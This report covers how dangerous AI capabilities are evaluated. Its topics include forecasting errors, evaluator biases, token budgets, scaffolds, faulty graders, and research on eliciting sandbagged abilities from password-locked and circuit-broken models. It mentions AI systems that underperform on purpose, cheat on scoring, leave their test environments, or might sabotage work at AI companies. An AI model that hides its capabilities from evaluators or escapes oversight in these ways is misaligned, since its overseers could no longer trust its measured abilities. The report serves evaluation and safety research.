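Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December amounts to a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate METR found for its 50% horizon between 2019 and 2025. The panel's medians would have been reasonable if that trend had continued. However, the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated a recent doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, which would have produced about 6 hours by the end of the year.

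For later years, the experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030. The median forecasts imply that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months, then take at least three years to grow from 3.4 to 8 hours, which is about the same proportional increase. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

METR may have trouble scoring these forecasts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. If the tests become less informative as models improve, models can exceed a forecast without the tests showing that it was too low.

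### Why did the errors run in opposite directions?

A general tendency to underestimate AI would explain only the virology forecast, and a tendency to overestimate it would explain only the laboratory one. Overestimating people could contribute to both. Forecasters who overestimated expert virologists would expect AI to take longer to match them, and those who overestimated novices would predict too many successes in the laboratory.

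Forecasters expected novices to have a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a 2.25-fold increase. The observed rates in the laboratory were 6.6% and 5.2%. Applying the expected increase to the observed 6.6% lowers the forecast with AI from 27% to about 15%. Overestimating novices' success without AI therefore accounts for roughly half the error, but the corrected forecast is still nearly three times the observed rate.

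Checking the virology forecast in the same way would require the participants' guesses about the human team's score. Results from a related test on human pathogens do show that experts can score low. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, SecureBio says a score of 31% is above the median expert's, while the models in the report's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%. The comparison isn't exact because the experts answered questions chosen for their own specialities, while the models answered the full set.

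Novices can get useful help from a model on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy across a set of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long-form virology test, where novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it 0.58, a statistically similar result. Getting useful short answers therefore doesn't ensure that novices can use a model for longer work.

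The models' mistakes also mattered in the laboratory. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA-assembly task. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than people without it, but ordered the correct materials at about the same rate. An expert might have noticed the errors, but a virology test made up of experts' questions in experts' vocabulary would not measure how often a novice misses them.

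It is less clear how much better the participants could have used the models. Everyone had four hours of training in AI use, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), thinks such trials might underestimate real-world capability, because users may learn slowly and others may take months to build good tools around a model. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit.

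Hong and colleagues had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by watching someone else. More than half the novices without AI succeeded at it. AI also helped most clearly on this task, so the results don't fit a simple rule that AI helps with written knowledge but not with practical skill. Most of the failures came in assembling DNA and producing the virus. Having to complete three separate tasks also makes failure more likely. If success at each were independent, a person would need about a 65% chance at every task to have a 27% chance of completing all three.

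Part of the laboratory error may reflect a general tendency to overestimate the effects of interventions, rather than beliefs about AI in particular. Hong and colleagues cite research by DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), who found that forecasters on average overestimate the effects of treatments in social science.

Anchoring could have contributed to either error. In the virology survey, forecasters may have started from the weaker scores of older models, and in the laboratory survey from the news that o3 had beaten the virologists. But a plausible anchor is easy to find once we know the direction of the error. To show that an anchor had affected forecasters, researchers would have to give them different starting values and compare their answers, and neither survey was designed to do that.

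## Does anchoring distort how people judge AI systems?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe the classic experiment on anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. The participants then estimated the percentage themselves. People whose number was 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people whose number was 65 gave a median of 45%. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

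The two starting numbers were 55 points apart, and the median estimates were 20 points apart. A little over a third of the difference therefore carried over into the answers, even though everyone had watched the number come from a wheel.

People also anchor on numbers they work out for themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

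The same habit could explain some common errors about probability. If one marble in ten is red, the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, replacing the marble each time, is 52%. People tend to underestimate such chances, which Tversky and Kahneman attribute to starting from the 10% chance for a single draw. If nine marbles in ten are red, the chance of drawing seven reds in a row is 48%, and people tend to overestimate it because they start from 90%. An attacker who needs a model to succeed only once in seven attempts is like the first case, and a novice who has to complete seven laboratory steps is like the second. Anchoring on the success rate for one attempt or step would lead people to underestimate the danger from the attacker and overestimate the danger from the novice.

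### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems acceptable. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka, for example, may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, and work downwards.

Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, a review of the research, object that adjustment only explains the effect of anchors people know to be wrong. People have no reason to adjust from a plausible anchor, yet plausible anchors also affect estimates. The review favours Mussweiler and Strack's account, selective accessibility. When people consider whether African countries' share of UN membership is above or below 65%, they test the possibility that it is 65%, so they recall facts that would fit, such as the size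 of the continent. Those facts are still easy to recall when they make their own estimate.

Mussweiler and Strack tested this by asking people whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. The participants then had to decide as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were words. The price in the question changed which facts about cars came to mind. People recognised words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster after the high price, and words linked to cheap cars faster after the low price.

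More thought should help if people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon, but under selective accessibility it can make anchoring worse, because it turns up more evidence that fits the anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had more information about what they were judging anchored more strongly. Both processes may occur, with adjustment mattering mainly when people come up with the anchor themselves and know it is wrong.

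### Expertise, rewards and warnings

Englich and Mussweiler studied trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. All the judges considered the same case, but some saw a prosecutor's demand for 34 months in prison and others saw a demand for 12 months. Those who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, again about a third of the difference between the anchors. The demands influenced inexperienced law students to a similar degree.

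A real prosecutor's demand contains some information, so a judge might reasonably give it weight. But the judges in this study knew that a computer science student had made the demand. In a later experiment, legal experts also anchored on a demand determined by throwing dice.

*Moody experts* (Englich and Soder, 2009) compared junior lawyers with students of other subjects. The 163 participants read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time and then wrote about a happy or a sad event in their own lives. They saw a demand for either 3 or 9 months on probation before choosing a sentence.

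| Group | Average sentence after a demand for 3 months | Average sentence after a demand for 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers, happy | 5.4 months | 8.6 months |
| Junior lawyers, sad | 4.9 months | 7.4 months |
| Other students, happy | 5.0 months | 5.3 months |
| Other students, sad | 3.1 months | 6.2 months |

The lawyers anchored in both moods, but the other students anchored only when sad. Englich and Soder suggest that sad people think more thoroughly and so find more evidence for the anchor. The overall pattern was only just statistically significant, so the effect of mood is uncertain, but the lawyers clearly anchored. They also rated their certainty in their decisions higher, at 6.4 out of 9 compared with 4.8 for the other students.

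Rewards and warnings don't seem to reduce anchoring much. Mussweiler and colleagues report experiments by Wilson and others (1996) in which anchoring did not decrease when people were offered a prize for the best estimate, or when they were told about the bias and the direction in which it would push them. Training that only tells evaluators to beware of anchoring is therefore unlikely to achieve much. Considering reasons why the anchor might be wrong is more promising.

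### Errors that resemble anchoring

Evaluators can stay too close to their expectations even without anchoring on a number. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) describes this wider problem among analysts at the CIA, where he worked for many years. Analysts interpret new information through a mental model, the beliefs and assumptions they already hold about a subject. Heuer considers this unavoidable because analysts have to make judgements before the facts are complete, but he argues that people are usually too slow to change their models. He supports this with psychological research and well-known intelligence failures, though the failures only illustrate the errors and can't show how common they are.

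Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a new model can break into a computer network, and the previous model she tested succeeded in 10% of attempts. If she anchors on that figure, her estimate for the new model will be too close to 10%, whatever she believes about it. Confirmation bias, by contrast, requires her to already believe something about the new model. If she thinks it is weak, she may dismiss its successes as luck and accept its failures without checking them.

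An evaluator can also fixate on her first hypothesis, even if she weighs every result fairly. She might assume from the start that the model fails because it lacks skill, and never consider that one of its tools is broken. More failures will then seem to support her explanation, although a broken tool would produce them too. Heuer's historical examples include Israel's belief in 1973 that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies. He advises analysts to record surprises, since several small ones together may show that the original explanation is wrong.

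Mirror-imaging means assuming that others reason as you do. American analysts have relied on this assumption when judging other countries' nuclear plans. In 1977, American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, but many analysts dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy against whom it could use a nuclear weapon effectively. In 1998, the United States failed to foresee India's nuclear tests, partly because analysts assumed the threat of American sanctions would deter the new government.

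Heuer notes that the analysts who knew least about South Africa were especially likely to dismiss the evidence. Knowing more about the other party may therefore protect against mirror-imaging, even though expertise did not protect the judges from anchoring. Such knowledge is harder to get about AI. An evaluator may expect a model to struggle with a task because people do, or to attack a network in the same order as a human intruder. Specialists can make the same mistake about other people. The virologists who expected 30% of novices to complete the laboratory tasks without AI may have been picturing how they would do the work themselves, though nobody has tested that explanation.

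### Anchoring in ratings of chatbots

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 crowd workers rated replies from three simple chatbots that the researchers had trained on Reddit conversations. The workers scored each reply for readability and coherence (relevance to the conversation), using any number they liked. About half also saw a reference reply with a score of 100 on both measures.

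When both questions were on one screen, the average rating was 72.9 with the reference and 58.9 without it. With a separate screen for each question, the averages were 69.0 and 61.3. The effect was larger for readability than for coherence.

Some of this difference may not be bias. On a scale with no fixed maximum, a rating of 60 means little until people know what 100 stands for, so they may simply have used the reference reply to understand the scale. Santhanam and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the reply itself. A fairer test of anchoring would show everyone the same reply and vary its score. The researchers describe the study as exploratory, and each of the four groups had only 18 to 22 people.

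The reference also changed how much the raters agreed with each other. When both questions were on one screen, agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. When the questions were on separate screens, agreement rose sharply for coherence but fell slightly for readability. People who share an anchor can agree without being right, although researchers often treat agreement as a sign of good ratings. This matters for capability tests if several reviewers read the same earlier score before giving supposedly independent opinions.

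### Confirmation bias in checking AI answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems with more knowledge than they have. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They estimated how likely each option was to be right, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then revised their estimates. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. The answers it had given before the experiment were right on three of each person's four questions.

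After the conversation, people's odds on the AI's answer rose on average by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they still became more confident in the wrong ones.

Some of that movement was reasonable. Participants began only slightly better than chance, and anyone who accepted all the AI's original answers would have scored 75%. After talking to the AI they scored 71%, so their attempts to judge when it was wrong lowered their overall score. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both options. This made them less inclined to follow the AI and more accurate when it was wrong, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

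The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a third. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

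Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Final accuracy was 74% without a research guide and 73% with one, and neither group did better than GPT-4 alone.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias. Someone who finds support for one claim in an explanation may become more confident in all of it, including the part that is wrong. But easily found web pages may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so even an unbiased person could have reached the wrong answer. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign some people to do the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. Ten people did work without AI and averaged 73%, but they were not part of the randomised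 comparison. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%.

### How far does this apply to capability evaluators?

These participants were crowd workers, freelancers, students and lawyers, and none of them was testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Recchia and colleagues note that little empirical work exists on cognitive biases even in scalable oversight. The claims that professional evaluators anchor on an earlier model's score, and that this makes them stop testing too soon, are therefore inferences from other fields.

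The effect may be smaller among evaluators. An earlier model's score contains real information, unlike a number from a wheel, so giving it some weight is not a mistake. Evaluators also see test results that can contradict their expectations. But they often choose which tests to run, and the evidence from judges gives little reason to think that experience alone would protect them from anchoring.

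The bias could also go in either direction. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study trusted the AI too much when it was wrong. An evaluator who believes a model is weak could instead underrate it, and one who has just read an alarming report could see danger in an ambiguous result. To measure this, researchers could give professional evaluators identical test logs but different scores for the previous model, then compare their estimates and the hours of further testing they request.

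A rough calculation suggests how much an anchor might matter. Suppose the evidence justifies a 30% probability that a model has a dangerous capability, but the evaluator starts from 5%. If she closes only two-thirds of that gap, as in the experiments with the wheel and the judges, she will settle on about 22%. After a clean result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.40, she will lower her estimate to 14%, when it should be about 20%.

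An anchor that is too high can do more damage. If the evidence justifies only 5% and she starts from 60%, the same pull brings her estimate to 23%. After the clean result, she will put the chance that the capability is present at 15% instead of 3%, and may hold back a harmless model.

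## How can mistaken assumptions hide a capability?

A wrong belief about a model can lead evaluators to leave out a whole subject, accept only one way of doing a task, or stop a test too early. They may also mistake a broken test for a failure by the model, or stop looking for a capability because the model lacks another one they thought it required.

### Subjects left out of the tests

Evaluators choose tests partly for convenience. For its 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, METR picked 77 tasks because they were easy to work with, and acknowledged that some were rather artificial. Its report on OpenAI's later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered two threats: AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and AI keeping itself running without human help. The report did not assess misuse, persuasion or weapons of mass destruction. METR had assessed sabotage inside AI companies for GPT-5, but left it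 out this time, partly because it found it hard to decide which kinds to cover.

METR published these exclusions, so a careful reader knows that its finding of low risk applies only to the two threats, but someone who reads only the headline may think it covers more. A capability missed in this way usually leaves no record, because there is no test result to correct. People discover it when they use the model, or when a model does something its testers had not planned for, as the agents that left their test environments in 2026 did.

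### Tests that expect one route

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 often used a correct method slightly different from the one the benchmark's developers had expected. The automatic grader marked these answers wrong. It also rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences. When the developers checked the failures by hand, they accepted the answers to eight tasks and removed a ninth that had become impossible, which raised the score from 78% to 95%.

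The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, so few got far enough to expose these problems. A grader can therefore work well for weak models but become less accurate as models improve, which is when evaluators most need it to detect a new ability.

Counting every unexpected route to success as a capability would cause false alarms. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is far outside the range METR considers reliable. An attacker wouldn't care about breaking a test's rules, but a trick that works only on the scoring software would be useless against a real company. Evaluators have to examine the model's method to know whether it would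 work outside the test.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts at a cyberattack, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For 10 attempts this is about 18%, so an evaluator who stops there will see no successes about 82% of the time. For 200 attempts it is about 98%. The evaluator would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

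The attempts are not independent if the same obstacle stops many of them. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts against one company network in five and never against the other four, its average success rate is still 2%. But an attacker who wants to break into one particular network gains much less from trying again.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if every attempt is independent | Chance of a success against one randomly chosen network |
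|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% |
| 200 | 98% | 20% |

A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs can try a different network each time, so the first column of probabilities applies to him. The number of attempts evaluators should allow therefore depends on the threat model as well as the AI's success rate.

The user also has to recognise a success. Of 200 attempts, four would work on average. An attacker can easily tell whether a program has given him access to a computer, but someone with 200 laboratory protocols might need weeks to test each one. If he can't tell which ones work, his chance of picking one that does is still 2%.

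*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that measured how much this kind of feedback can help. Models could submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Resubmission raised the score by 25.2 percentage points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Even the smaller gain overstates the benefit to a real user, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, while a user would have to choose one. In a small pilot, a second language model could often choose well enough to recover much of the difference on some benchmarks.

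More attempts also make it more likely that a faulty grader will pass a failed attempt. If the grader wrongly accepts 0.5% of failed attempts, a model that cannot do the task has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 200 attempts. In part of their analysis, McFadyen and colleagues guarded against flukes by counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five separate runs.

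### Budgets and tools

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use in an attempt. This was reasonable when larger budgets helped models little, as METR found with GPT-4o. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change with models released around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

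AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a change in time horizons. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours on cyber tasks. With 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. AISI notes elsewhere that the longest task in this set takes 12 hours, so the higher estimate extrapolates slightly beyond the tasks tested. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so a forecaster who relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and their rate of progress.

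A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer. AISI found that this relationship is roughly proportional, at least in cybersecurity and software. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Gains are smaller on other benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, running each task five times in each condition.

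| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
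| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget was tiny, yet its scores barely rose either. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. This fits the cyber results but can't be the whole explanation, because scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 8.3 points even when models had no tools or feedback. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

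More tokens do not always help much. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used until then, but benefited only modestly from going beyond 5 million. Evaluators can check whether a token cap is too low by plotting the success rate against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score understates what the model can do.

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the budget. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code, before any grading errors were corrected. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own, although the task sets were not identical. An evaluator who tries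 only one scaffold, whether her own or the model developer's, may pick the worse one.

### Faults that look like inability

A pass rate does not distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that does not try. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cyber tasks. One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts, often by submitting an apology as its answer. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve those tasks. These refusals were easy to find in the transcripts, but a model that underperforms on purpose may leave no such message.

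METR (2024) recommends that evaluators do some basic elicitation and then study the failures that remain. A failure is "spurious" if general improvements to the scaffold or further training could probably fix it fairly easily, and "real" if it reflects a limit of the model. Of 152 failed runs by GPT-4o, METR classed 78 as spurious and 68 as real. The other six needed task-specific changes.

METR then took ten runs in which GPT-4o had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff returned each run to that point, generated new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the ten succeeded, which shows that some of the failures did not reflect firm limits on what the model could do. Some of the four might have succeeded on an ordinary second attempt, though, and ten runs chosen because they contained one fixable mistake can't show how much better GPT-4o would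 have done overall.

Faulty tasks can also hide a capability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers. The errors included contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions and faulty grading. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

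If the agents averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, they must have averaged about 1.6% on the flawed ones. Removing the flawed tasks therefore doubled the average, but this doesn't show that the agents could have done corrected versions. Kirgis and colleagues had also started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. They list plenty of errors that raised scores on other tests, such as cyber exercises whose answers agents found in online blogs.

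METR found a smaller effect when it reviewed failures by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the original uncertainty range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR acknowledged that reviewing only failures biases such corrections upwards.

Broader revisions can raise some scores and lower others. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its task set that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because of confusing instructions or scoring errors. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance.

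### Precursors a model may not need

METR based its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on precursor capabilities. It reasoned that if AI systems can neither automate AI research nor survive independently, the risk of AI taking control from humans is probably low. But it also warned that a model without either ability might still contribute to a takeover, for example by sabotaging work at an AI company. Nobody has observed this happening.

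Test design can also hide a capability. Cooling Tower is an AISI exercise that tests attacks on industrial control systems. Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. An attacker who already had access to the equipment, or had a colleague who could provide it, would not need the model to get through that network. Evaluators could test the model's skill with the equipment separately by starting it past the network stage.

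Evaluators make a related assumption when they expect successive models to gain abilities in a fixed order. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. A model that is weaker overall can therefore still be better at a particular dangerous task, and comparing average scores would hide this.

### What company reports leave unexplained

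Outsiders can look for these errors only if a company explains how it got from its results to its conclusion. Critics said in 2025 that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't. OpenAI, for example, said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported. But OpenAI didn't say what result would have put o3 over the threshold. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help with the key stages of making a weapon, but it supported this with six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison.

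The critics also thought the companies tested too weakly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, based on single attempts. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

The companies come closest to answering this criticism in their policies, such as OpenAI's cutoff scores set in advance and Anthropic's risk reports. These commitments address part of the criticism, but a cutoff helps an outsider only if the company publishes it and explains why a model below it would be safe. Companies have some reason to withhold details, since a full account of a biological test could be dangerous.

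METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a fuller explanation. METR estimated that, in the worst case, OpenAI's models might reach a 50% time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and argued that even 20 hours would be too short for either threat. It named tasks that would still be too hard and listed the OpenAI statements it had relied on without checking. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, which limits METR's independence, but readers can still identify the step they disagree with.

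### How much effort is realistic?

AISI's figures suggest that real attackers can often afford more tokens, tools and attempts than evaluators might expect, although testers who keep adding these could eventually find abilities that no attacker could afford to use. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber attempts cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, the 200 attempts in the earlier example would cost $2,000, or about $500 per success. A criminal group could easily pay that, and many individuals could too.

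Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as failed attempts use more tokens. An attacker who wants value for money would sensibly choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but a state that needs to break into one particular network might spend far more. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing across a wide range of budgets, to show what well-resourced attackers could do as well as what everyone else could.

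Realism also involves more than a budget. METR argues that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on software benchmarks, and it found that agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. An attacker may also have few chances before defenders notice. Evaluators can account for these limits in the threat model, but they should keep them out of the capability score. If they build the limits into the score by allowing only a few low-budget attempts, they won't know what the agent can do once those limits change.

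An agent acting on its own is limited by the computing power it can access, which inside an AI company could be far more than an outside attacker can buy. Limits based on price also become outdated. If the cost per token falls by nine-tenths, the 200 attempts will cost $200, and many more people will be able to afford a capability that evaluators dismissed as too expensive, even though the model hasn't changed.

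## Can evaluators tell "cannot" from "did not"?

A model can have all the tools, tokens and attempts it needs and still perform below its best. An ordinary evaluation can't settle whether this has happened, because nobody knows the model's true ability to check the evaluators' conclusion against. Some researchers have therefore started to hide abilities in models. They know what they hid and how to switch it on, so they can measure how much of it testers recover and how often testers wrongly suspect a model with no hidden abilities.

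### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a much weaker one. They trained a model to give the strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and the weak model's answer otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the real one.

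Suppose a locked model scores 25% without the password and 90% with it. If testers raise the score to 77% without using the password, they have recovered 52 of the 65 hidden points, or 80%:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

Krasheninnikov (2024), a co-author of the paper, reports in slides of the same title that fine-tuning on only a few correct demonstrations was enough to unlock the models. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the good ones, also worked unless the locked model was so weak that it produced almost no good attempts.

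*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks. Steering, which alters a model's internal state while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues also built harder-to-unlock "circuit-broken" models, whose extra training disrupts their internal state whenever the password is missing.

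### Changing the model's internal state

Le and colleagues think steering failed because of how researchers had done it. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Le and colleagues record the activations when a model answers honestly and when it holds back, and the average difference between the two gives them a direction, *v*. At a few selected layers, they then replace the activation's position along that direction with its honest value, *t*, and leave the rest of the activation *h* unchanged:

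*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

They call this reference-grafting. Earlier steering methods added a fixed push, but the lock works more like a switch. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 along the direction and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached about +31, roughly 61% of the way between them, and then rose sharply. Moving the position to 0 covers 29% of the distance, and on average this recovered only 34% of the hidden performance.

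On school science questions, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, while adding random noise to the weights, another proposed method, recovered at most 3%. Grafting also recovered 94% and 99% on two of Hofstätter and colleagues' locked models, but only 44% on a third. On code, grafting recovered at least 92% in three models that specialise in programming and 39% in a general-purpose model.

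A direction measured on school science also recovered hidden answers to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so evaluators could measure it on a harmless subject and use it on a dangerous one. But it did not work across different kinds of sandbagging. A direction taken from models that researchers had told to underperform recovered almost nothing from models they had trained to do so. Le and colleagues also used the direction as a detector. Within one kind of sandbagging, a direction fitted on science questions caught every case on WMDP with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but across kinds it did no better than guessing.

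Grafting also needs a reference example of the model's honest state. The researchers could get one by entering the password, but an auditor wouldn't have it. When Le and colleagues built a reference without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance on WMDP.

Circuit-broken models also limit what evaluators can recover. Grafting slightly lowered the scores of those that Le and colleagues built, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. Grafting seemed to recover 89% on one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models when the test measured only which answer the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore suggest an ability that the model can't use in practice.

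Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for the effect of sandbagging in attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. They linked heads whose outputs varied together and sorted them into groups. When they instructed four models to underperform, the links within groups became sparser, whichever of four methods they used to find the groups. The smallest drop was 0.31 percentage points, only slightly more than the largest change from rewording the honest prompt, which was 0.24 points.

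They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, or trained a small number of parameters in those heads on correct answers. Mistral-24B, for example, scored about 24% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when told to underperform. Training the selected heads raised this to 71%, compared with 68% for full fine-tuning. Results on Hofstätter and colleagues' models were more mixed.

| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
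|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

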